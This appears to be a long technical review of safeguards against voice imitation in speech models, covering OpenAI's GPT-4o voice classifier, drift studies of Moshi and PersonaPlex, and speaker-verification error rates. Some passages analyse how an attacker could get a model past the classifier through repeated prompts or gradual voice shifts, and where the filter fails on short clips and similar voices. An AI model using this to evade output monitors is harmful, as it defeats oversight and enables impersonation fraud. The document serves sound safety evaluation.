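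The figure for other languages is also an average. In the web edition, OpenAI describes the results as a sample across roughly the 20 most-spoken languages and warns that performance will not be the same in all languages. Suppose 20 languages contributed equal numbers of alarms, and the classifier did as well in 19 of them as it did in English. A precision of 0.76 in the remaining language would pull the average down to 0.95. Speakers of that language would get more than seven times as many false alarms per correct alarm as English speakers do. The classifier could do even worse in languages outside the sample, for which OpenAI gives no figures.

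OpenAI doesn't explain why language affects the classifier. The classifier may have learned the preset voices mainly from English speech, which could make it worse at recognizing them in Hindi or Arabic. GPT-4o's pronunciation may also contribute. Red-teamers found that the model sometimes used a non-native accent in languages other than English, which changes the rhythm and vowels that a classifier might use to recognize a speaker.

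In a separate test, OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o treats users with different voices equally, but it didn't report how often the voice classifier ended the conversations. The test used three system voices and 27 recorded voices from a wide range of countries to ask the questions. OpenAI found little difference in the accuracy of the answers and none in the model's refusals, but all the questions were in English and the assistant always spoke in the preset voice "shimmer".

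### OpenAI's case that the remaining risk is minimal

OpenAI concludes that the remaining risk of unauthorized voice generation is "minimal". It argues that a user will now hear an imitation in full only if the model changes voice, which it rarely does, and the classifier misses the change, which it never did in the test.

This argument is strong for accidental imitations, even if the test was small. Suppose the model changes voice in one conversation in 10,000 and the classifier misses 1% of those changes, which is the upper limit on its miss rate after a perfect score on 300 deviations. Users would then hear an undetected imitation in about one conversation in a million. Most of these would do little harm, since the only listener is usually the person whose voice the model copied. False alarms don't weaken the argument, because they inconvenience users without letting an imitation through.

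But multiplying the two rates assumes that the classifier catches voice changes in real use as well as it caught those in the test. That assumption could be wrong if the same conditions weaken both parts of the safeguard. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that poor input audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o's safety behavior less robust, though it doesn't say whether this affected the voice classifier. Noise in the user's audio shouldn't affect the classifier directly, since it checks the model's output. An interruption might, because it can leave only a fraction of a second of speech to judge, and speaker-recognition software generally makes more errors on short clips.

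The argument is weaker against someone who is trying to make the model copy a voice. They can choose the target, try many prompts and keep the ones that come closest to working. If half of the attempts make the model change voice and the classifier misses 1% of the changes, one attempt in 200 succeeds. A prompt that works once may keep working, for example because it moves the voice away from the preset in small steps. But an attacker may not get unlimited attempts, because OpenAI can respond to repeated alarms from one account and says it monitors use and acts on violations.

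OpenAI asked its red-teamers to test for impersonation and to attack the safeguards as it developed them. It doesn't report how often they got past the voice classifier, and none of the three sources of test clips consists of deliberate attempts to fool the classifier. No one outside the company published a check of the result. The system card includes assessments by two outside organizations, METR and Apollo Research, but they examined whether GPT-4o could act autonomously or scheme against its overseers.

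### Changes since August 2024

OpenAI wrote that its system "currently" catches every meaningful deviation, but the system has changed a great deal since. Ahmad and colleagues warn that models and products often change after a red-teaming exercise, so the exercise's findings may no longer apply to the current version. The same caution applies to a test of a classifier, especially one that depends on a particular set of reference voices.

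OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) announced a service that lets other companies build spoken applications. It launched with six preset voices, and on 30 October 2024 OpenAI added five more, which it described as having greater range and expressiveness. Each new preset needs its own check for false alarms, because a very expressive voice may differ more from its reference sample than a calm one.

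Besides offering preset voices, OpenAI now lets its business customers create a voice from a written description and use it with GPT-Live. A classifier trained to recognize a few fixed presets would need retraining to handle such a voice, while one that compares speaker embeddings would need only a sample of the voice as a reference. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which design it uses, so it is unclear whether the 2024 results apply to these voices.

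OpenAI says that GPT-Live has safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person's voice, but doesn't describe how they work. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) contains no precision or recall figures for changes of voice, in English or any other language.

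## Tests of speech models without a voice filter

OpenAI's 2024 test measured how well the classifier caught wrong voices, but not how often GPT-4o produced them. If a model almost never left its own voice, a classifier would have few wrong voices to catch but could still raise false alarms. Measuring how often a model uses the wrong voice requires running it without a filter and comparing its voice with the one it should be using. Few developers have published such a test, and the detailed ones are of open models.

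### GPT-Live with its outside safeguards switched off

The GPT-Live System Card of 8 July 2026 contains OpenAI's latest evidence, in a short passage. Internal and external red-teamers, working in several languages, tested the models "with no system level mitigations", so no separate program could block a bad output. The earliest versions also had no safety training, and two more rounds of testing followed as the safeguards improved. The tests included impersonation, speaker identification and altered audio. OpenAI used the early findings to decide which risks needed work, and it lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas that were already "policy-compliant by default".

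This suggests that the model keeps to its own voice without added safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't explain what "by default" covers. GPT-4o learned to keep to its preset voices in post-training. If GPT-Live did too, OpenAI may regard that as ordinary product training rather than safety training. In that case, the early versions would already have had the training that matters most here. OpenAI also doesn't state the policy that testers applied, which might permit a comic impression of someone's manner in a preset voice.

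OpenAI doesn't report how often the models imitated voices, or the number of attempts or conversations needed to calculate a rate. It also doesn't say whether anyone compared the models' audio with the testers' own voices. A tester who asks for a celebrity's voice will notice whether the model imitates it, but might not notice half a second of audio in their own voice.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still runs the 2024 classifier. The card describes only general checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation. When these detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources or end the call. The card does not mention a program that checks the speaker's identity. Such a program could be one of the general checks, or OpenAI could have retired it because the new models seemed not to need it. OpenAI also says its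 monitoring lets it "measure prevalence" of policy violations, so it could probably count changes of voice if it still looks for them.

### Moshi in its first 45 seconds

Kyutai tested directly whether Moshi takes on the other speaker's voice. In 2024 its researchers generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, and used the first stretch of speech from each as a reference clip. They ran every later stretch of Moshi's speech through WavLM, a speaker verification model, to obtain an embedding x. With m and o as the embeddings of Moshi's reference and the other speaker's, a stretch counted as a failure if

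cos(x, o) > cos(x, m)

that is, if it lay closer to the other speaker than to Moshi. The researchers left out stretches that began in the first 15 seconds, to avoid comparing the reference with itself.

Moshi's voice was closer to its own reference in 10,249 cases (98.7%) and to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). The researchers also grouped the stretches by starting time. Moshi was closer to its own voice in 98.4% of those that began 20 to 25 seconds into the conversation, and in 99.1% to 99.3% of those in each of the four later groups, which covered starting times up to 45 seconds. They concluded that the voice doesn't drift, and that using one consistent voice when teaching the model to converse is enough to make it robust.

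A failure rate of 1.3%, or about four failures every three hours, is low for a research model but would be high for a product. If every failure were a real imitation and the rate stayed the same, a user would hear an imitation about once in every nine five-minute conversations. OpenAI surely means something much less frequent by "rare instances".

Many of the 133 cases may not be imitations. The test always picks one of two reference voices, even for a laugh or a burst of noise that resembles neither. Embeddings of very short stretches of audio are also unreliable. Kyutai doesn't report that anyone listened to the failures, which would have taken an afternoon and shown which were imitations. The test could also have missed some imitations, because a voice that moved almost halfway toward the other speaker would still pass. And the synthetic partner probably doesn't cough, talk over road noise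 or break off mid-sentence, so the test may not cover the kind of noisy and inaudible messages that OpenAI linked to some of GPT-4o's imitations.

### Why an average similarity can hide a slip

PersonaPlex is a harder case than Moshi because it has to speak in whatever voice a short sample supplies. To test this, Roy and colleagues set aside 2,630 voice samples and used a version of WavLM to compare the model's speech with the sample it was given, in a benchmark of short exchanges. The version NVIDIA released publicly scored 0.65, up from 0.57 for the experimental version. The researchers credit a new synthesizer, which kept each speaker's voice more consistent in the training conversations.

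Moshi and three other fixed-voice models didn't use the sample, so their scores of 0.00 to 0.10 aren't evidence of drift.

PersonaPlex's own score isn't evidence of a steady voice either. If the experimental version had used a completely wrong voice in one reply out of 100, with a similarity of 0.05 instead of 0.57, its average would have fallen by only about 0.005, even though users of a commercial assistant would complain about a fault that common. Roy and colleagues also didn't compare the output with the user's voice, so their score can't show whether the model imitated users.

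A more useful test would follow the voice from turn to turn. *SpokenUS* (2026), which presents a model that plays a human caller in test conversations, compares each turn with the first one and with the one before. Together, these comparisons can distinguish a gradual drift from a sudden slip. If a voice's embedding rotated by 10 degrees in the same direction at every turn, neighboring turns would have a similarity of 0.98 and seem fine, but the similarity to the first turn would fall to 0.50 after six turns. A sudden slip would lower both figures at once.

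Even turn-by-turn comparison can miss a slip that lasts only a word or two. *SpeakerSleuth* instructs the AI models that judge a dialogue's consistency to ignore short interjections and background noise. That is reasonable for deciding who is speaking overall, but a stray "yes" in the user's voice would not be counted.

Researchers also lack a good collection of real slips, so *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) uses examples constructed by joining three speech segments with half-second silences. Half of the 128 clips keep one speaker throughout, and half change speaker, either abruptly or by a smooth blend. Such a set can test a detector, but it can't show how often speech models drift, because the researchers chose how many clips would drift.

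### Conversations that last ten minutes

Kyutai's finding of no drift holds only for the first 45 seconds. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed Moshi and three other open models for much longer. For each model, they simulated 90 English conversations with a target length of ten minutes. A language model wrote the user's lines in reply to the speech model, and a synthesizer spoke them. The simulated user always waited for the speech model to finish. If the speech model failed to respond three times in a row, the conversation ended.

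The researchers used the first minute of each model's speech as the reference and compared the speaker embeddings from every later minute with it. The voice moved away from the reference in three of the four models.

| Model | Similarity to its own first minute | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Declined gradually | Stopped answering; 96.7% of conversations ended early |
| PersonaPlex | Declined throughout the conversation | Quality of replies fell from 4.90 to 1.08 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
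| Raon-SpeechChat | Declined mainly in the last two to three minutes | Quality of replies fell from 4.62 to 1.03 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Stayed fairly stable | Typical delay before answering rose from 0.39 to 1.89 seconds; 66.7% of conversations ended early |

Moshi therefore passed a test of under a minute but drifted in a ten-minute one. The two results don't conflict, because Kyutai tested whether Moshi sounded more like the other speaker than like itself, and a voice can change a lot without becoming more like the user's. Kim, Lee and colleagues found drift but didn't compare the models' voices with the simulated user's, so their study doesn't show whether the models imitated the user.

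Some of the decline may come from garbled speech rather than a change of speaker. In the final minute, the speech from PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat had word error rates of about 98% when compared with the text the models were generating alongside it. Some of the speech in the study degenerated into noises that weren't words. An embedding of babble will differ from an embedding of clear speech even if the same person produces both. MiniCPM-o's voice may also be less stable than it appears, because the later minutes include only the conversations that were still running. Two-thirds had ended by the tenth minute, and those may have been the ones in which the voice would have changed.

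A likely reason for the late failures is how these models store a conversation. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep only the latest 3,000 frames, or four minutes, and discard the oldest frame whenever a new one arrives. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) varied the length of this window, W, and recorded when each model broke down. Prolonged silence began after about 1.6 W (roughly six and a half minutes for a four-minute window) and gibberish after about 2.7 W (roughly eleven minutes). When the researchers kept the first entry in memory and discarded later ones as usual, no run produced gibberish.

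They didn't measure the voice, but their account suggests how PersonaPlex might lose it. Its voice sample sits at the start of the context and drops out of the window after about four minutes. The model then has to copy the voice from its own recent speech, including any small errors. Its training didn't prepare it for this, because Roy and colleagues trained it on sequences of at most 164 seconds. The missing sample can't be the full explanation, since Moshi drifts too and doesn't use one. Researchers could test this by keeping the whole sample in memory and measuring whether the voice still drifts.

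Kim, Godiva and colleagues also provide indirect evidence that one slip can make further slips more likely. They inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, in conversations where nobody had mentioned it, and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted the word, the more often the model used it, although voices may not behave the same way. The effect was strongest in PersonaPlex.

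Instructions about speaking style also lose their effect over a conversation. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested several speech models that were told at the start to keep a particular style throughout. Most followed the instruction best in the first turn and less and less afterwards. Style is different from vocal identity, since a model can whisper or shout in the same voice. But GPT-4o's voice sample also comes at the start of the conversation, so it would be worth knowing whether its influence weakens in the same way.

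### Refusing a request is not the same as never slipping

For GPT-4o, the closest thing to an outside test without a voice filter is evidence from its refusals. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an October 2024 version of the model on 180 audio tasks with its safeguards in place. The model often refused to separate the individual voices in a recording of people talking at once. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's limits on reproducing copyrighted material were responsible, because GPT-4o avoids producing speech outside its preset voices. They offer a similar explanation for its complete refusal to turn a musical score into singing.

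Lin and colleagues make clear that this is a conjecture. A simpler possible explanation is that a conversational model declines to separate overlapping voices because it can't, since the task requires specialized software. The researchers think difficulty probably explains several other refusals, including those for tasks about musical pitch.

GPT-4o's refusals were also inconsistent. Two tasks required it to judge whether two clips came from the same speaker, and it tended to refuse one and answer the other, probably because the instructions were worded differently. It was willing to repeat a user's sentence with a different emotion. That task could have shown whether the model would imitate the user, since it had a recording of the user's voice and a reason to reproduce what it had heard, but Lin and colleagues don't report whose voice it used. They detected refusals only from the written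 response, by searching it for words such as "sorry" and by asking a text-only language model to judge it.

To refuse, a model has to recognize a request and choose words that decline it. Accidental imitation involves no request, and it can occur when the model's words are appropriate but the tokens that carry the sound of its voice are wrong. For example, a model could say that it can't imitate the user while speaking in the user's voice. Training a model to refuse every request for a copied voice can therefore leave accidental imitation uncorrected.

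The two behaviors also need different tests. To test refusals, a tester writes requests for voice imitation and counts how many the model turns down. To test for accidental imitation, the tester needs to run many ordinary conversations, some long and noisy, in which nobody mentions voices, and compare the output with both the reference voice and the user's. OpenAI's finding about voice cloning and impersonation in GPT-Live seems to come mostly from requests. Kyutai tested for accidental imitation, though the conversations were short and probably free of noise.

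### Whether better training can replace the filter

The case for dropping the filter is that training makes the model less likely to imitate unauthorized voices, while a filter can only cut off the conversation after the model has done so. If GPT-Live really kept to its voices with no outside safeguards, OpenAI has made progress since GPT-4o, and each further improvement weakens the case for a filter. As the model improves, a filter catches fewer real slips but raises just as many false alarms, so at some point it does more harm than good.

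That point depends on how bad an imitation is compared with a needless interruption. Let s be the share of conversations in which the unfiltered model changes voice, r the filter's recall and f its false alarm rate. Let H be the harm of an imitation and C the harm of a wrongly ended conversation. When slips are rare, interrupting users is worthwhile if

s × r × H > f × C

A false alarm rate of 0.042% is one of several that fit OpenAI's published figures. At that rate and with perfect recall, a filter would be justified for a model that wrongly imitated a voice in one conversation out of 1,000, even if an imitation were only half as bad as an interruption. If the model did so in one conversation out of 100,000, an imitation would have to be at least 42 times as bad to justify the filter. That is debatable when a user briefly hears their own voice, but easy to believe when a fraudster uses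 a stranger's voice. However, a fraudster blocked by a filter on one product could still use PersonaPlex, which is public and copies voices by design.

The case for keeping the filter is that training is reliable only in conditions like those it covered. One example comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues, who also tried to train the faults away. They had each model generate conversations in short segments, where it still performed well, and joined these into 400 conversations of about ten minutes. They then trained a copy of the model to behave late in a long conversation as the original had in the corresponding short segment. Part of this training was to match the original's internal values that control the sound of the speech. This reduced the decline over ten minutes, but the retrained models broke down badly in 20-minute conversations. They avoided this only when the researchers also changed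 the design so that the model kept recent speech in full and older speech in compressed form. With both changes, the loss of speech quality and voice consistency was 71% to 96% smaller than in the original models.

So a developer who relied on training alone would need to foresee how long people will talk, in what noise and with what interruptions. A filter that compares the latest stretch of output with a stored reference doesn't depend on the model's memory of the conversation, so it can catch a failure in the 20th minute as easily as in the first, even one that nobody anticipated. This independence is the filter's main advantage, and more training can't supply it. The advantage is greatest for models that take their voice from a reference, because they must keep the ability to change voice. GPT-Live is one such model if it speaks in voices that OpenAI's business customers have designed.

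The published evidence favors keeping the filter. Moshi's measured failure rate is too high and too uncertain to justify removing it, and the ten-minute tests revealed changes that a short test would have missed. OpenAI's statement about GPT-Live supports removing the filter but includes no numbers. To be 95% confident that an unfiltered model slips in fewer than one conversation out of 100,000, a developer would need to test it in about 300,000 conversations as long and noisy as real customers' conversations and find no slips.

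## Laboratory measurements of how well software tells voices apart

A voice filter needs software that can judge from a short stretch of sound whether the right voice is speaking. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its classifier does this, but researchers have studied the task, called speaker verification, for about two decades, and their measurements indicate what such a program could achieve. The best systems rarely make mistakes on several seconds of ordinary speech but make many more on a second or less. A filter that checks constantly has to make almost no mistakes.

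### From a sound wave to a decision

Most speaker verification systems work in similar stages. The audio usually arrives as 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) cuts it into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes each frame's energy in 80 frequency bands. These energy values are the spectral features, and a second of speech yields about 8,000 of them.

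A neural network called an encoder then turns the frames into features that depend on who is speaking. A pooling step combines the features over time, for example by averaging them, and a final layer often reduces the result to a speaker embedding of a few hundred numbers.

Developers train the encoder to identify the speakers in a large set of recordings. In *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025), this set contains about a million recordings of 5,994 people. Training usually requires the correct speaker to score higher than the others by a margin, which brings the embeddings of one person's clips close together. Developers then discard the part that names the training speakers and keep the part that produces embeddings, which also works for people who weren't in the training recordings.

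To compare a reference embedding r with an output embedding e, the program computes their cosine similarity:

cos(r, e) = (r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + r_d e_d) / (|r| × |e|)

Here d is the number of values in each embedding, and |r| is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose embeddings had only three values, the reference was (2, 3, 6), which has a length of 7, and the threshold was 0.5. If a stretch of output has the embedding (6, 3, 2), which also has a length of 7, the similarity is (12 + 9 + 12)/49, or 0.67, and the program accepts it. If the next stretch has the embedding (6, 3, −2), the similarity is 9/49, or 0.18, and the program raises an alarm.

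The similarity threshold has to suit the encoder. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 61.7% for a fixed threshold of 0.9 on embeddings from Wav2Vec2, a general-purpose speech encoder. Flagging every clip would have scored 66.7%, because half of the test clips contained a change of speaker. General-purpose encoders can give two different speakers a similarity well above 0.9, because much of what they encode is common to all speech.

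### A fixed list or any reference voice

A developer with only a few presets could instead train a classifier to pick a voice from a list. Such a program typically computes a score z for each of the N presets and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

Suppose four presets receive scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their probabilities are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If a stranger's voice fits all four presets much worse and every score drops by 5, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The program can therefore favor one preset even when the voice matches none of them. A developer can add a "none of these" category, but the program has to learn it from examples and may not recognize a voice unlike any of those examples.

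The fixed list has the advantage that a developer can generate as much speech as it likes in each preset voice, including laughter, whispers and many languages, so the classifier can learn each voice's full range.

A service with customer-made voices would still need speaker verification, because it works for a new voice without retraining. If the developer has several samples of a voice, it can average their embeddings, as Li, Cheng and Li (2025) do for one of their tests in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*.

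### Error rates on the standard benchmark

The usual benchmark is VoxCeleb1, which *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) describes as more than 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. Researchers test programs on pairs of these clips and report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. In a voice filter, a false acceptance lets a wrong voice through, and a false rejection is a false alarm.

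The i-vector, a statistical method that predates neural encoders, had an equal error rate of 8.8% on the original list of pairs. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) introduced an encoder that became a common baseline. Its pooling step can draw on different frames for different features. This table compares this encoder with two recent systems, and the older figures come from a comparison by Li and colleagues. The hard list contains only pairs matched for gender and nationality.

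| System | Year | Parameters | Original list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 2020 | 15 million | 0.87% | 2.12% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 with added speaker layers | 2025 | 586 million | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| ReDimNet2, largest version | 2026 | 12 million | 0.29% | 0.99% |

Li and colleagues started from a model trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabeled speech in 143 languages. Their lowest error rates also depend on score calibration, which adjusts each similarity score after the comparison. Without calibration, the error rates were 0.14% and 0.73%. ReDimNet2's error rates are nearly as low with about a fiftieth of the parameters, which matters for a program that must run throughout every conversation.

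Error rates are much higher on other kinds of speech. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 public systems on 26 sets of recording pairs, grouped into 11 types of difficulty such as distance, accent and overlapping speakers. The best system, also based on w2v-BERT 2.0, had an average equal error rate of 9.96%, about 70 times the 0.14% reported for VoxCeleb1. Changes of genre, such as from one type of broadcast to another, were the hardest, and even the strongest systems had error rates of 26% to 27% on them.

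A speaker-verification version of WavLM ranked 17th of the 18, with an average of 25.16%. Kyutai's test of Moshi also used a WavLM model, so errors by the measuring software could explain some of the apparent failures. The two versions may differ, though, and clean synthetic voices should be easier to compare.

An equal error rate also describes a threshold that a voice filter would probably not use, and the balance of errors changes quickly as the threshold moves. In *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, a standard encoder rejected 13.4% of same-speaker pairs when the threshold let through only 1 in 1,000 different-speaker pairs from the hard list, and 27.9% when it let through only 1 in 10,000. Such settings suit a bank that wants to keep impostors out. A voice filter instead needs a threshold at which the right voice almost never fails, and the important measure is how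 many wrong voices then pass, which a single equal error rate doesn't show.

### Why short clips are harder

A clip of ten seconds contains most of the sounds of a language, so differences between words largely average out. A clip of half a second may contain one syllable, and its embedding depends heavily on which one. In *FineSpeaker*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on several encoders, including their own, which they designed for short clips. These are equal error rates on the original VoxCeleb1 list:

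| Encoder | Full clip | 2 seconds | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.98% | 2.9% | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| ReDimNet-B4 | 0.57% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| FineSpeaker | 0.67% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 9.1% |

Cutting clips to one second multiplied the error rate by roughly six to eight, and cutting them to half a second by 14 to 20. FineSpeaker was slightly worse than ReDimNet-B4 on full clips but better on clips of one second or less. FineSpeaker is designed to focus mainly on neighboring frames and to separate the voice from the words.

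Other studies found the same pattern with different absolute rates. *Recursive Attentive Pooling for Extracting Speaker Embeddings from Multi-Speaker Recordings* (2024) shortened both clips in each pair, and the equal error rate rose from 1.4% at five seconds to 2.7% at three, 5.2% at two and 16.4% at one. A voice filter should do better, because only the output has to be short and the reference can contain minutes of speech.

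Training an encoder on short clips recovers part of the accuracy it loses on them. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports an error rate of 18.4% for a standard encoder on one-second clips, 10.3% after retraining on short segments, and 8.3% with a further method that fills in missing information from an archive of voice features. But that method did worse than the standard encoder on three-second clips. A developer should therefore train and test the encoder on audio of the length the filter will use.

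An encoder's published score on full clips is a poor guide to its performance on shorter ones. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran the public version of ReDimNet2 on random four-second windows and measured an error rate of 1.60%, against the published 0.29% for full clips. They caution that the window length may not explain the whole difference. After further training on seven speech datasets, the rate fell to 0.35%.

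The error rate also depends on the speech material. The average error rate across the 18 systems that Shangguan and colleagues tested fell from 31.2% for half-second VoxCeleb clips to 4.7% for three-second ones. On a collection of Chinese celebrity recordings, it fell only from 36.1% to 15.6%.

Short speech samples are also a problem when an assistant uses a generated preset voice. The assistant often answers with just "yes" or "sure", and the filter has no more speech to analyze once the reply ends.

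### Difficulties that a generated voice avoids

Recording conditions cause much of the difficulty in speaker verification. In *SVeritas*, Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2025) used recordings of real meetings to compare microphones close to the speaker with ones farther away. For women's voices, the equal error rate of ReDimNet rose from 12.1% to 35.0%. A filter that checks the model's output on the company's server avoids this problem because that audio hasn't passed through a microphone or a room. The preset voice also doesn't change with age or illness.

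Audio codecs, the programs that compress sound for phone calls and internet connections, are mostly avoidable as well. They remove detail that an encoder may rely on. In *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations*, Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that four well-known encoders all did worse when recording conditions didn't match. Borodin and colleagues used codecs, filters and noise to create 26 degraded versions of the VoxCeleb1 clips. ReDimNet2 had an error rate of 7.2% on these. Further training on similar distortions and more varied speakers helped reduce the rate to 2.0%, which was still more than five times as high as on the undamaged clips.

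The filter can check the audio before the server compresses it for the user's connection. It can't avoid distortions from the speech model's own neural codec, because every generated sound passes through the codec's decoder. If the developer makes the reference sample with the same model, both samples contain the same distortions, so the distortions should matter less.

### Changes of language, emotion and manner

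The preset voice still has to speak in many languages and moods, and each can move its embedding away from the reference. In *Towards Language-Agnostic Speaker Verification*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) note that recent studies found lower accuracy when the language changes, even though the aim is to recognize a voice whatever it says. Baali and colleagues also list cross-language pairs among the conditions that substantially degrade performance. But language seems to be a smaller problem than accent. In tests by Shangguan and colleagues, error rates averaged 24.8% for accent and dialect, while cross-language pairs weren't among the six hardest groups, which all averaged at least 15.5%.

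Both effects could contribute to the lower precision that OpenAI reported outside English. A developer could store a separate reference for each language but would need to handle conversations that switch languages mid-sentence.

Emotion has a larger measured effect. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested 12 encoders on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors speaking with different emotions.

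| Reference clip | Test clip | Average equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 8.3% |
| Fearful | Fearful | 19.1% |
| Neutral | Fearful | 25.6% |

Fearful speech was harder to recognize even when both clips were fearful, so adding emotional samples to the reference would probably solve only part of the problem. A good filter would do better than the absolute rates suggest, because five of the encoders weren't trained specifically to recognize speakers. Kamel and colleagues also warn that the matched and mismatched tests used different numbers of pairs, and that they can't attribute the difference to emotion alone. But an expressive preset voice clearly needs testing while it sounds afraid, amused or angry.

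Whispering should be harder still, because the vocal cords don't vibrate and the voice loses its pitch. Shangguan and colleagues include whispered Chinese speech in their benchmark, but their published analysis combines it with emotional speech and with Lombard speech, the louder, clearer speech that people use in noise. The systems that did best on whispers were often not the best on Lombard speech, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. A developer therefore can't assume that an encoder that handles one unusual way of speaking will handle another.

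Baali and colleagues tested encoders on Lombard speech, the louder speech people use in noisy places. Several of the stronger encoders had error rates below 2.5% when both clips were Lombard speech, but all the encoders did worse when one clip was ordinary speech. The loud voice was still recognizable, but it didn't match a reference of ordinary speech well. A reference with a wider range of speech could help considerably with this kind of change.

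### Synthetic speech on both sides

VoxCeleb1 and most of the other benchmarks contain recordings of people, while a voice filter judges speech from a model. Baali and colleagues tested part of this difference. Each of their pairs consisted of either two real recordings of one speaker or a real recording and a synthetic copy of the same voice. The encoder was supposed to accept the real pairs and reject those with a synthetic copy.

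ECAPA-TDNN and ReDimNet both had an equal error rate of 5.9%. The MFA-Conformer encoder made no errors, while the basic version of WavLM had a rate of 25.7%. So most of the stronger encoders placed a synthetic copy noticeably farther from the real person than they placed another real recording of that person, even though nobody had trained them to detect synthesis. All the published rates are multiples of 1/101, which suggests the test had only about a hundred pairs of each kind.

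This is a reason to use the preset voice's generated speech as a voice filter's reference rather than the actor's studio recording. The preset voice would score lower against the recording than against its own generated speech, so the developer would have to lower the threshold to avoid false alarms.

It could also make imitations slightly harder to catch. If the model copies a user, the same decoder produces both the copy and the preset voice, so they share artifacts. The copy may therefore be closer to a generated reference than a recording of the user would be. Baali and colleagues didn't test pairs of two synthetic voices, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer should measure it on imitations from its own model.

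Baali and colleagues found that disguising or altering speech to mislead these systems could also greatly increase their error rates.

### Users who sound like the preset voice

Of these tests, VoxCeleb1's hard list, which pairs speakers of the same gender and nationality, comes closest to testing similar voices. ReDimNet2's error rate rises from 0.29% on the original list to 0.99% on the hard one, and FineSpeaker's error rate on one-second clips rises from 3.8% to 6.4%. The hard list still understates the problem, because two people of the same gender and nationality may sound nothing alike. A test using siblings or good mimics would be stricter.

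The filter examines only the model's output, so a user's resemblance to the preset voice matters only if the model imitates that user. The copied voice may then be close enough to the reference to pass. Suppose a service has ten million users of the same gender and nationality as the actor, and 1 in 1,000 of their voices would pass as the preset. The filter would miss imitations of those 10,000 people. If each had one conversation, and the model imitated the user in 1 conversation out of 10,000, about one of them would encounter an undetected imitation.

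An accidental imitation would also do these users less harm, since a voice that the software can't distinguish from the preset may sound much the same to the listener. But listeners don't always judge voices as the software does, and a user may recognize their own accent or habits of speech in a voice that the encoder accepts.

A filter could also compare the output with the user's voice and raise an alarm when the output is closer to the user's voice than to the preset's reference, which was Kyutai's criterion for Moshi. This would help with most users, but not with those who sound like the preset. For them, small variations in normal speech would sometimes bring the output closer to the user's voice and cause false alarms.

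Another approach compares each score with the scores of other voices. A similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a match if many unrelated voices score 0.45 against the same reference. Li and colleagues combined a correction of this kind with one for clip quality, and their error rate on the hard list fell from 0.73% to 0.55%.

The choice of preset voice matters too. Borodin and colleagues describe how large collections of voices contain "hubs", embeddings that lie unusually close to many others. If a preset were a hub, the encoder would rate it as similar to many users' voices. Developers could check for this by comparing candidate voices with thousands of recorded speakers before choosing one.

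### Hundreds of checks in one conversation

A filter examines a window, a fixed length of recent audio, and repeats the check after a shorter or equal time called the hop. If each check has a false alarm chance of f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A filter that checks generated speech every second makes 600 checks in ten minutes. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the filter would interrupt about 5.8% of normal conversations with that much generated speech. To interrupt only 0.1%, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1.7 in a million per check.

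These targets are far below the benchmark error rates. At a false alarm rate of 0.12%, the lowest equal error rate in the comparison above, 600 checks per conversation would interrupt 51% of normal conversations. At FineSpeaker's 3.8% for one-second clips, practically every conversation would end early. A developer therefore has to set the threshold much lower than the equal-error-rate threshold, which lets more wrong voices pass each check.

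In an example with invented numbers, the preset voice has an average similarity of 0.70 to its reference, a similar-sounding user has 0.35 and an unrelated voice has 0.10. Each voice's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08.

| Threshold | False alarms per check | Unrelated voice passes a check | Similar voice passes a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | about 1 in 11,000 | about 1 in 11,000 | 27% |
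| 0.33 | about 2 in a million | 0.2% | 60% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.33 nearly meets the stricter target for false alarms. This has little effect on detecting unrelated voices, because if the filter misses one, it will almost certainly catch it at the next check. But at the lower threshold, most checks miss the similar voice, and if its score stays high for some time, the filter may never catch it.

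Real scores probably don't follow a bell curve so neatly. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* offers a mathematical limit on the errors of a threshold check for clips of three segments:

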